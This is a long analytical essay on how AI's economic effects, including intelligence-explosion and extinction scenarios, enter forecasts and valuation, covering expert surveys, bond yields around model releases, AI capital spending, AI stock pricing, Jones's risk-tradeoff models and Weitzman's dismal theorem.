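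*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charts US GDP per person since 1870 and extends it to 2050 under several scenarios. In a "benign" singularity, machines learn to produce everything and output rises sharply. In another scenario, malevolent machines cause human extinction and output falls to zero.

Wynne and Derr do not assign a probability to either path. They call both hypothetical and see "little empirical evidence" for giving them much weight. Their preferred scenario adds 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth for a decade, which would raise output by about 3%. The 0.3-point figure is at the bottom of a range of estimates from Goldman Sachs, whose median of 1.5 points would raise output by 16%.

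Richey objects in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the Dallas Fed drew the two extreme lines without a model. He is right that their shapes are no guide to what would happen, but the chart includes outcomes that a single central forecast leaves out. Anyone using the chart in a valuation would have to supply the probabilities, and "little evidence" could mean one chance in twenty or one in ten thousand.

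### How wording and selection change the answers

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, respondents rated how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Roughly half of those who answered gave it about even odds or better.

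That sounds far more confident than the 8% and 20% in METR's pilot, but the question is conditional on AI already doing nearly all the research, with no date set for when that happens.

Small changes in wording can affect forecasts. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, they answered 2116. A machine that does every task better should be able to do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people imagine "tasks" and "occupations".

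An early report on the LEAP panel incorrectly stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* that the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should answer 35%. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report but defended asking about the panel, on the grounds that researchers can later check such forecasts.

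A commenter on the post also objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious, since it includes robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Respondents who expect less have to choose "slow" anyway, and the descriptions may lead others to expect faster progress. Growth forecasts may be biased in the opposite direction. Karger and his coauthors suggest that people stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently.

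The panel's forecasts for AGI are also hard to reconcile with the 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by the 80% gives only about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. This definition is stricter than the rapid scenario because it requires AI to beat top professionals in every such occupation, so both sets of forecasts could be sincere. But they give very different impressions of how soon the panel expects transformative AI.

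Survey results also depend on who responds. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers who answered a similar question in the AI Impacts survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

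Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and his coauthors contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Giving underrepresented economists more weight hardly changed the main results, but weighting can't correct for differences in attitude. An economist willing to spend eight hours on forecasts about AI may take the subject more seriously than one who ignored the invitation.

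### The record of past forecasts

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites earlier work that found this on three well-known tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. In late 2025, the median expert on the institute's own panel predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on a set of very hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

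This miss is less dramatic than five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader pointed out in the comments that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five solved problems and 14% is about two. However, the results on the other benchmarks make luck a less likely explanation for the underestimates.

The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon gives a clearer test. In April 2026, the best AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. This was in effect a forecast of a slowdown, because METR's 50% measure had recently been doubling every 131 days. At that pace, the 80% horizon would have reached nearly six hours by the end of the year. Within three weeks of the survey's start, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

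Other forecasts have been too optimistic about AI. Good's ultraintelligent machine wasn't built by the time he expected, and AI slowed down the programmers in METR's first trial, although experts had predicted a large speed-up. The trial suggests that people can underestimate how well AI will score on tests and still overestimate how much it will help with real work. So even if past underestimates of benchmark scores justify a higher estimate of AI capability, they don't necessarily justify raising a growth forecast by as much.

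Forecasts of an intelligence explosion have also moved in both directions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI goes from superhuman programming to superintelligence within about a year. Its December update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), pushed back the group's median date for the full automation of coding by roughly three to five years. More of the change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research than from new evidence. If rebuilding a model can move the median by several years, the range of dates from any single version is probably too narrow.

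A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, revised their forecast in the opposite direction in 2026. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had been well above the forecaster's expectations. One surprise didn't justify a large change, since some models will be bigger improvements than others, but Opus 4.6 was again better than expected, even after adjusting for Opus 4.5.

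Revisions like these may hardly affect the usual growth forecasts. LEAP panellists in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than respondents to the Karger survey had, but their economic forecasts were much the same. This can happen because, in the economists' forecasts, doubling the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 28% would raise expected growth in 2045–2049 by less than 0.2 percentage points. But it would raise the chance of growth above 10% from 0.9% to about 1.6%.

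## Market prices and investment

Investors forecast AI's effects too, and unlike most survey respondents, they lose money when they are wrong. Market prices might therefore contain better information about an intelligence explosion than surveys do. But a price depends on how much investors expect to value an extra dollar when the payoff arrives, as well as on the payoff's size and likelihood. After an explosion, an extra dollar would matter less to people whom AI had made rich and more to people who had lost their income to it, and it would be worth nothing if humans had gone extinct.

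| What investors come to think is more likely | Long-term real interest rates | AI stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that makes most investors much richer | Rise | Unclear, because profits rise but investors value them less |
| Growth that leaves most investors poorer | Fall | Rise, as insurance |
| Human extinction | Rise | Fall |

If a new AI model made both shared prosperity and mass displacement seem more likely, their opposing effects on interest rates could cancel out. Rates might then hardly move, even though investors had become much more confident that AI would transform the economy.

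### Interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of either explosive growth or extinction would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that money now, so they borrow more and save less. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save. In either case, borrowers have to offer lenders higher rates.

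A standard formula for the real interest rate is roughly

r = ρ + γg + h − γ²σ²/2,

where ρ is people's impatience, γ is their risk aversion, g is the expected growth of consumption, h is the annual probability of extinction, and σ² is the variance of consumption growth. With γ at 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by two points, and an extra point of extinction risk raises it by one. Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save more as a precaution.

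In a forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in that time or markets are badly wrong. They have since added evidence from many countries. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes this evidence as showing that medium-term real rates are higher where actual or expected growth is higher. Earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship. These countries' growth rates differ by a few percentage points, so the data can't show how rates would respond to growth of 30%.

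Low interest rates are good evidence against a near-certain intelligence explosion but weak evidence against a 10% chance of one. A safe bond pays the same amount whatever happens, so its price depends on the average value of a future dollar. Outcomes in which dollars are almost worthless add very little to that average, however extreme they are.

For example, suppose consumption would normally grow by 2% a year for 30 years, but an explosion raises growth to 30% a year for the last ten. Consumption would then end up about 11 times as high as it would have been without the explosion. The table shows how much the 30-year real yield would rise if γ is 1.

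| Probability | Explosion | Extinction before the bond pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 5.7 points | 7.7 points |
| 100% | 8.1 points | Nobody would lend |

A 10% chance of this explosion doubles average consumption in year 30 but raises the yield by only 0.3 points. In May 2026 the actual 30-year real yield on US government bonds was about 2.7%, according to Wachter and Wachter. That is consistent with a 10% chance of an explosion like this one if the yield would have been 2.4% without AI, and with a 50% chance if it would have been 0.7%. Nobody knows what the yield would have been without AI to within two points. Wachter and Wachter's model gives a real rate of 3.6% in an economy without AI, which is higher than the actual yield.

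Investors also have little reason to correct a mispriced bond. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 20 years could bet against long-term bonds, but would make money before then only if other investors came to agree. Profits are worth less after an explosion, and worth nothing if humanity goes extinct.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth takes different forms, so its link to interest rates is less clear. This seems right. Growth that makes existing goods cheaper gives people a reason to save less, but someone who expects to be able to buy a treatment for ageing in 2045 has a good reason to save more.

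### Bond yields around AI releases

Changes in bond yields around AI news are easier to interpret than the level of yields, because most other influences on interest rates change little in a few weeks. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. The decline usually began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

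Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. They also used a forecast from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. For 17 of the releases, the predicted date for general AI moved closer around the time of the release, and for the other 13 it moved further away. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 good-news releases. Random dates produced changes that large less than 1% of the time when the comparison covered 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 4% of the time when it covered 30. Another test, which doesn't assume that companies choose release dates at random, gives 3% and 12%.

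This is fairly good evidence that investors respond to AI news, but it comes from few events. The result stays statistically significant when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any single date, but not when they leave out certain combinations of two or three. One of the events, the release of GPT-4, came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which was also big news for the bond market.

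The direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument would suggest for good news about AI. In a simple model with a single typical investor and γ at 2, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If all 30 releases had the average effect, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points in three years, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that rapid AI progress made investors so pessimistic about growth, or that they had started with such a high probability of an extreme outcome.

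Andrews and Farboodi also found direct evidence that extreme outcomes aren't the whole explanation. Extinction would make an ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond that mature on the same date equally worthless, so a change in the probability of extinction shouldn't affect the ratio of their prices. But the ratio changed for long-term bonds.

Yields could also fall while investors become more optimistic about growth. If AI's gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, everyone else may expect to consume less and want more safe bonds. Wealthy owners tend to save much of what they gain, which adds to demand for those bonds.

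Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose instead that faster growth makes government debt safer. They cite official estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, federal revenue would fall by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, and they calculate that an extra half a percentage point of growth a year would put government debt at about 124% of GDP in 2055 rather than 172%.

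The evidence gives only limited support to the explanation that investors came to see government debt as safer. If they had, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found that its price mostly followed its usual pattern. Corporate bond yields also fell around good-news releases, and the gap between corporate and government yields hardly changed. However, the insurance covers only five years, so its price may not reflect later improvements in the government's finances.

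Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extends the study to open models, which anyone can download and run. According to Andrews and Farboodi, he found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones. This fits the explanations based on who gains from AI, since a closed model's profits go to its owner while an open model's benefits spread more widely. But each estimate rests on even fewer releases, because an already small set was split again.

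AI news also doesn't explain why interest rates have risen this decade. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, study the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and some economists attribute part of the rise to expected productivity gains from AI. But Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points during the three-day periods around AI releases. They took their approach to release dates from Andrews and Farboodi and from Björkegren, so their findings are not fully independent confirmation of the earlier results.

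### Growth implied by AI investment

AI companies' spending is another sign of what people with money at stake expect. Wachter and Wachter add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most AI data centres.

| Year | Capital spending | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
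| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

For comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI must have become to make this spending worthwhile:

1. They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced equipment as it wore out. AI equipment loses about 25% of its value a year, so the firms must have owned about $620 billion of it.
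2. In their model, the amount of equipment a firm wants is proportional to its productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of B, the firms want $620 billion × B.
3. Between 2024 and 2027, they have to build up to that level and replace what wears out. In billions of dollars, this costs 620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75B).
4. The firms' spending over those four years comes to $2,452 billion, which makes B about 2.7.

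Wachter and Wachter call this 2.7-fold rise in productivity a "boom". The AI sector produced only about 3% of output beforehand, so the boom raises GDP by about 5%.

About three-quarters of the $2,452 billion is forecast or estimated spending. The 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's estimate, because none of the firms has published a plan for that year. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, B would be about 2.4.

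Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of a further boom of the same size in 2029 and another 50% chance of one in 2030.

| Further booms | Probability | Total addition to GDP | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the 5% figure comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% figure because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a boom occurs. This choice largely determines the average addition to GDP, which is about 26% with their figure but would be less than 9% with a 10% chance each year.

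The paper's abstract gives the highest figure for the addition to GDP as 58 percentage points by 2030, but its introduction puts it at about 40. Wachter and Wachter don't explain the difference, but it probably comes from the time firms need to build data centres. If firms each year close a third of the gap between the equipment they have and the equipment they want, as the paper assumes, the addition to GDP is about 40% in 2030. It reaches 58% only after they have caught up, so 40% is the better figure for 2030.

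Wachter and Wachter infer the chance of a boom in the years after 2030 from the stock market. In May 2026, the S&P 500 index of large American companies paid dividends of about 1% of its price. If investors require a real return of about 8%, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year to provide the rest. A 4% chance each year of a 2.7x boom would produce that growth on average.

This estimate is rough. It applies the whole market's growth to the AI sector, and the 8% includes an assumed five-point premium for the risk of owning stocks. A three-point premium would lower the implied chance of a boom to under 3% a year. The dividend figure also leaves out the money firms return to shareholders by buying back shares.

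The last part of the model predicts interest rates and the *equity premium*, the extra return that investors require for holding stocks instead of safe bonds. The table shows the results for γ = 3.

| | Risk-free real rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| AI stays at 8% of the economy | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| AI stays at 19% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| AI stays at 39% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| AI is the whole economy | 4.2% | 3.5% |

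According to the abstract, the risk-free rate rises by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three, but the three-point rise occurs only if AI becomes the whole economy. If two more booms take AI to 39% of the economy, the premium rises by only 0.6 points. The premium rises because stocks pay the most in booms, when investors are already rich and value extra money least. The direction of the change in the premium is more reliable than its size, because the model's premium without AI is far below the five points that Wachter and Wachter assume elsewhere.

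### Whether the firms are right

Investment data can show what managers believe, but the managers may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, like the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which had far more capacity than customers wanted. Competition could also produce too much investment even if every firm is right about the technology. If five firms each build enough to serve 40% of the market, their total capacity is twice what the market needs.

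To test how much competition matters, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied boom ranges from 2.0x for Amazon to 6.1x for Oracle, so overlapping plans can't account for the whole result. Each figure still assumes that the firm's managers are right about AI. The true boom could also be larger than these figures imply, because cautious managers and firms that want to keep prices high may invest too little.

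A more basic difficulty is that very different beliefs can lead to the same spending. In Wachter and Wachter's equations, if AI hadn't yet raised productivity, firms would want the same amount of equipment whether it had a 50% chance of raising productivity 4.9-fold in the next year or a 10% chance of raising it 33-fold. The spending therefore can't show whether managers expect a fairly safe gain or are betting on a small chance of an explosion.

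Revenue will eventually provide a better test. In the model, the boom makes firms add a little over $1 trillion of equipment, which has to earn about 40% a year, 25% to cover wear and 15% to pay investors. Equipment and buildings earn a third of the sector's output, so that output has to rise by about $1.3 trillion a year. Most executives report that AI has so far had no effect on their firms' productivity. Wachter and Wachter write that the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the boom never comes.

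### AI stocks

Valuations of AI companies have risen very quickly. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026. By late September it was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). A modest change in investors' expectations could explain an increase of this size, which is 64%. If nearly all of a company's value came from one extremely profitable scenario, investors would only have to raise that scenario's probability from 10% to about 16%.

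Uncertainty about growth can also justify a high share price, as the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi have argued. Suppose investors require a return of 8% a year. If a company's dividends are certain to grow by 4% a year, its shares are worth 25 times next year's dividend, because 1/(0.08 − 0.04) is 25. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average is still 4%, but the shares would be worth about 14 times the dividend at 1% growth and 100 times at 7%. On average they are worth about 57 times the dividend, more than double their value when growth is certain.

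When investors learn the true growth rate, the price in this example will either rise or fall by 75%. A crash would not prove that the earlier price was irrational. The example assumes that investors require the same 8% return however uncertain growth is. That is reasonable for one small company, because investors can spread its risk by owning many others, but less so once the technology affects the whole economy. Pástor and Veronesi (2009) describe how this shift from company-specific to economy-wide risk during technological revolutions can make share prices rise and then fall, as in a bubble.

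AI stocks could also be expensive because investors fear AI. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a sudden improvement in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. With risk aversion (γ) of 4, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household. AI companies pay much higher dividends after the same event, so their stocks work as insurance. The insurance is only partial because much of the gain goes to founders and private investors, whose shares ordinary households can't buy.

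In Chen's calculations, a 1% annual chance of such an event is enough to make AI stocks roughly twice as expensive as other stocks relative to their dividends. A higher risk of extinction reduces this premium, because AI stocks are useful as insurance only if investors survive.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced the paper's model, proofs and most of the text, working from an outline and a set of tests by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. In a preface he wrote himself, Chen reports that Proposition 3, that households might rationally block AI development that would benefit society as a whole, is incorrect as stated because it holds only without extinction risk. The error came from his outline, and the AI agents that checked the paper missed it. The argument about insurance doesn't depend on that proposition, but the size of the effect depends on assumed values, especially γ and the household's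 loss.

Wachter and Wachter and Chen reach opposite conclusions about AI stocks because they make different assumptions about who gains from an AI boom. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a boom makes the typical investor richer, so stocks that pay off in booms are less attractive and must offer a higher return. In Chen's model, a boom makes the typical investor poorer, so the same stocks are more attractive because they serve as insurance. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of the chip maker NVIDIA moved much around AI releases. This is weak evidence against a large demand for insurance, which should grow when AI progress seems faster. But the effects described by the two models could both be present and cancel out.

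*Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) describes how overvalued stocks could leave lasting gains. In the paper's model, AI equipment does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save much of it. Their savings eventually lower interest rates, which makes it affordable to keep a much larger stock of equipment. The economy can therefore be stable with either a little AI equipment or a lot.

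Realistic expectations would leave the economy with little equipment. Too much optimism can move it to a high-equipment state, because high share prices encourage firms to build. Share prices must eventually fall, since even in that state they settle at a level just high enough for firms to replace what wears out. If prices fall after firms have built enough, the equipment and the higher output remain, although investors who bought at the peak lose money. If prices fall before then, the economy returns to where it started. Caballero's figures are illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how much equipment would be enough.

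The history of American railways supports the idea that a boom can leave something useful behind. Wachter and Wachter note that the network grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. It has since shrunk by about 63%, but most of the decline came decades after the boom, when cars and motorways replaced trains. AI equipment wears out much faster than track. At a depreciation rate of 25% a year, less than a third of its value remains after four years, so a slump of that length could destroy most of what a boom built, apart from long-lasting assets such as buildings and power connections.

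## How the spread should enter economic valuation

Market prices reflect investors' probabilities and preferences. A government, firm or household valuing AI to make decisions has to use its own probabilities and preferences, which requires more information than a single central forecast contains.

In a lopsided distribution, the most likely outcome, the median and the mean can all differ. Suppose AI multiplies consumption by a factor that follows a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. If the median is 2x and the standard deviation is 1 in natural logarithms, the most likely outcome is 0.74x and the mean is 3.3x. Three forecasters who agreed completely about this distribution could publish a loss of 26%, a doubling and a more than threefold rise, if each reported a different one of these measures.

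The problem is worse when outcomes fall into two separate clusters. In a hypothetical example, consumption has a 90% chance of rising 1.5x and a 10% chance of rising 100x. The median and the most likely outcome are both 1.5x, but the mean is 11.35x, and 88% of that mean comes from the 100x case. Neither outcome is near the mean, so a plan made for it would be wrong in either case.

The certainty equivalent is 2.28x with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and 1.66x with γ = 2. The table shows how these figures change with the extreme outcomes.

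| Gamble | Mean | Certainty equivalent, γ = 1 | Certainty equivalent, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 1.5x, 10% chance of 100x | 11.35x | 2.28x | 1.66x |
| The same, but with 10,000x instead of 100x | 1,001x | 3.62x | 1.67x |
| The first gamble, with 1% moved from 1.5x to 0.1x | 11.34x | 2.22x | 1.44x |
| The first gamble, with 1% moved from 1.5x to 0.01x | 11.34x | 2.17x | 0.63x |

Someone with γ = 2 gains almost nothing when the intelligence explosion becomes a hundred times larger. But a 1% chance of losing nine-tenths of consumption makes the gamble worse for them than a guaranteed 1.5x rise in consumption, even though the gamble's mean is more than seven times as high.

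With γ at 2, the utility of consumption c is −1/c, where today's consumption is 1. Even infinite consumption would add only 1 to today's utility, and a rise to 100x already adds 0.99. A fall to 0.1x subtracts 9, a fall to 0.01x subtracts 99, and the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. With γ at 1, gains are unlimited too, but each tenfold rise in consumption adds the same amount of utility.

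The mean is still the right figure for some purposes, such as estimating average tax revenue across all scenarios, but it is a poor guide to how much better off people should expect to be.

### How much extinction risk a boom is worth

None of these gambles includes extinction, which the formula −1/c would treat as infinitely bad. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Charles Jones deals with this by setting the utility of death at zero and adding a constant to the utility of being alive. He asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth.

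In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a chance δ that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years to use it. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% that another year of growth adds. A 2% chance is as bad as losing 12%, so society shouldn't use the AI at all. The cutoff is about 1.7%, whatever the value of γ.

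If δ is 1%, society should start but eventually stop, because life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption as people get richer. It should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate. Here g/δ is 10.

| Risk aversion | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 55x | 40 | 33% |
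| γ = 2 | 1.57x | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.27x | 2.4 | 2% |

The table shows that two people who agree about the technology and its dangers could disagree by a factor of nine or more about how long to use it, only because one is more risk-averse. It can't show how long anyone should run an AI, because Jones's values for δ are, in his words, "completely made up".

The second model replaces the annual risk with a single chance of extinction when society adopts AI. The next table gives the largest chance worth accepting for growth of 10% a year and for an immediate singularity, which here means infinite consumption, each with and without a fall in the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year.

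| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption is easy to check. With γ at 2, a year of life has a utility of 6 today and could never exceed 7. If consumption would otherwise never grow, it would be worth accepting a risk of up to one in seven, about 14%, of losing the future in order to reach the maximum immediately. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver part of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

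Longer lives change the answer because the value of extra years isn't capped the way the value of extra consumption is. In slides from 2025, Jones explains that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone, but do need more years to enjoy what they already have. In his model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and with his discount rate this alone would justify a risk of about 25%. Faster growth adds very little to that when γ is 2 or 3.

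The result depends heavily on whether AI would double life expectancy and whether people could get the same cures without the risk. Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same either way. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

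Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, since there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Part of this rise comes from his assumption of a constant birth rate, which means lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%.

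Rich and poor people also have reason to disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ at 2, someone who consumes twice the American average should accept an annual extinction risk of only 0.8% for growth of 10%, while someone who consumes half the average should accept 4%. This assumes that the growth reaches both of them. The formula is unsuitable for people in severe poverty, because it implies that life on less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, is worse than death.

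The same utility function also applies if some of the 90% chance of 1.5x in the earlier gamble becomes a chance of extinction. With γ at 2, an extinction risk of just over 1% cancels the benefit of the 10% chance of 100x. The risk has to be 6.6% to do so when γ is 1.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop advanced AI. He compares the danger to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

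The right budget also depends on whether safety spending works. In Jones's baseline, there is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Half of this risk is unavoidable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the rest. With γ at 2 and no value placed on future generations, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The best budget falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to zero if it is 0.1%.

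Jones then draws the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges, centred on or near the baseline values. The average budget across 10 million simulations is 8.1% of GDP, about half the baseline figure. A third of the simulations give a budget of zero, and 65% give at least 1%. The average is lower than the baseline because several inputs are multiplied together, so a low value for any one can make spending pointless, however favourable the others are.

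In this model, using central values for the inputs overstates the average result, but in the growth formula for AI research, using the central value of r understated the average gain. So a forecaster can't correct a central estimate by always adjusting it in the same direction.

The 8.1% is the average of the best budgets across the simulations, each calculated as if the government knew all the inputs. A government has to choose one budget without knowing which simulation is closest to reality. A rough calculation with Jones's ranges puts the best single budget at between 10% and 11% of GDP, because the harm from spending too little when safety work is effective outweighs the waste when it isn't. Any of these figures could be far off, since Jones chose the ranges himself and has no data on how well such spending works.

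### The dismal theorem

Extinction is finitely bad in Jones's models because he gives death a utility of zero. Without some such limit, an unlikely catastrophe can overwhelm everything else in a valuation. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind, the "dismal theorem". Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption people should give up today for one extra, guaranteed unit in the distant future. If Y is the natural logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, the answer is proportional to the average of e^(−γY). His argument has four steps:

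1. If Y follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the average is finite. Terrible outcomes become unlikely faster than an extra unit becomes valuable.
2. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has much fatter tails.
3. In those tails, the probability of a fall in Y shrinks only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially.
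4. So the average is infinite for any positive γ, no matter how strongly people discount the future.

More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough for the average to be finite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up nearly all their consumption now to protect the future. Weitzman doesn't recommend this. He adds a parameter, similar to the value of a life, for how bad the end of civilisation would be. The average is then finite but depends heavily on that parameter, which is presumably very large. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

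William Nordhaus accepts the warning about tails but considers the theorem's conditions very restrictive. He points out in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that utility has to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that the probability of near-zero consumption has to shrink slowly enough. If there is a limit on how far either utility or consumption can fall, the infinity disappears.

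He also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that the tail did not look fat enough for the theorem to apply. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions but much weaker evidence about AI, because a country in collapse can still trade with others or receive aid, and no historical record could include a case of human extinction.

Nordhaus's most useful contribution for valuing AI is a test of how much the tail of a distribution affects the best policy. Suppose planners keep buildings 100 metres from a fault line because of the largest earthquake they expect in a century. They then repeat the analysis with thousand-year and ten-thousand-year earthquakes, and so on. If the best distance hardly changes, the tail is irrelevant. If it changes a lot but eventually settles, Nordhaus calls this *weak tail dominance*. If it keeps growing, to 200,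 400, 1,000 metres and beyond, there is *strong tail dominance* and no best policy.

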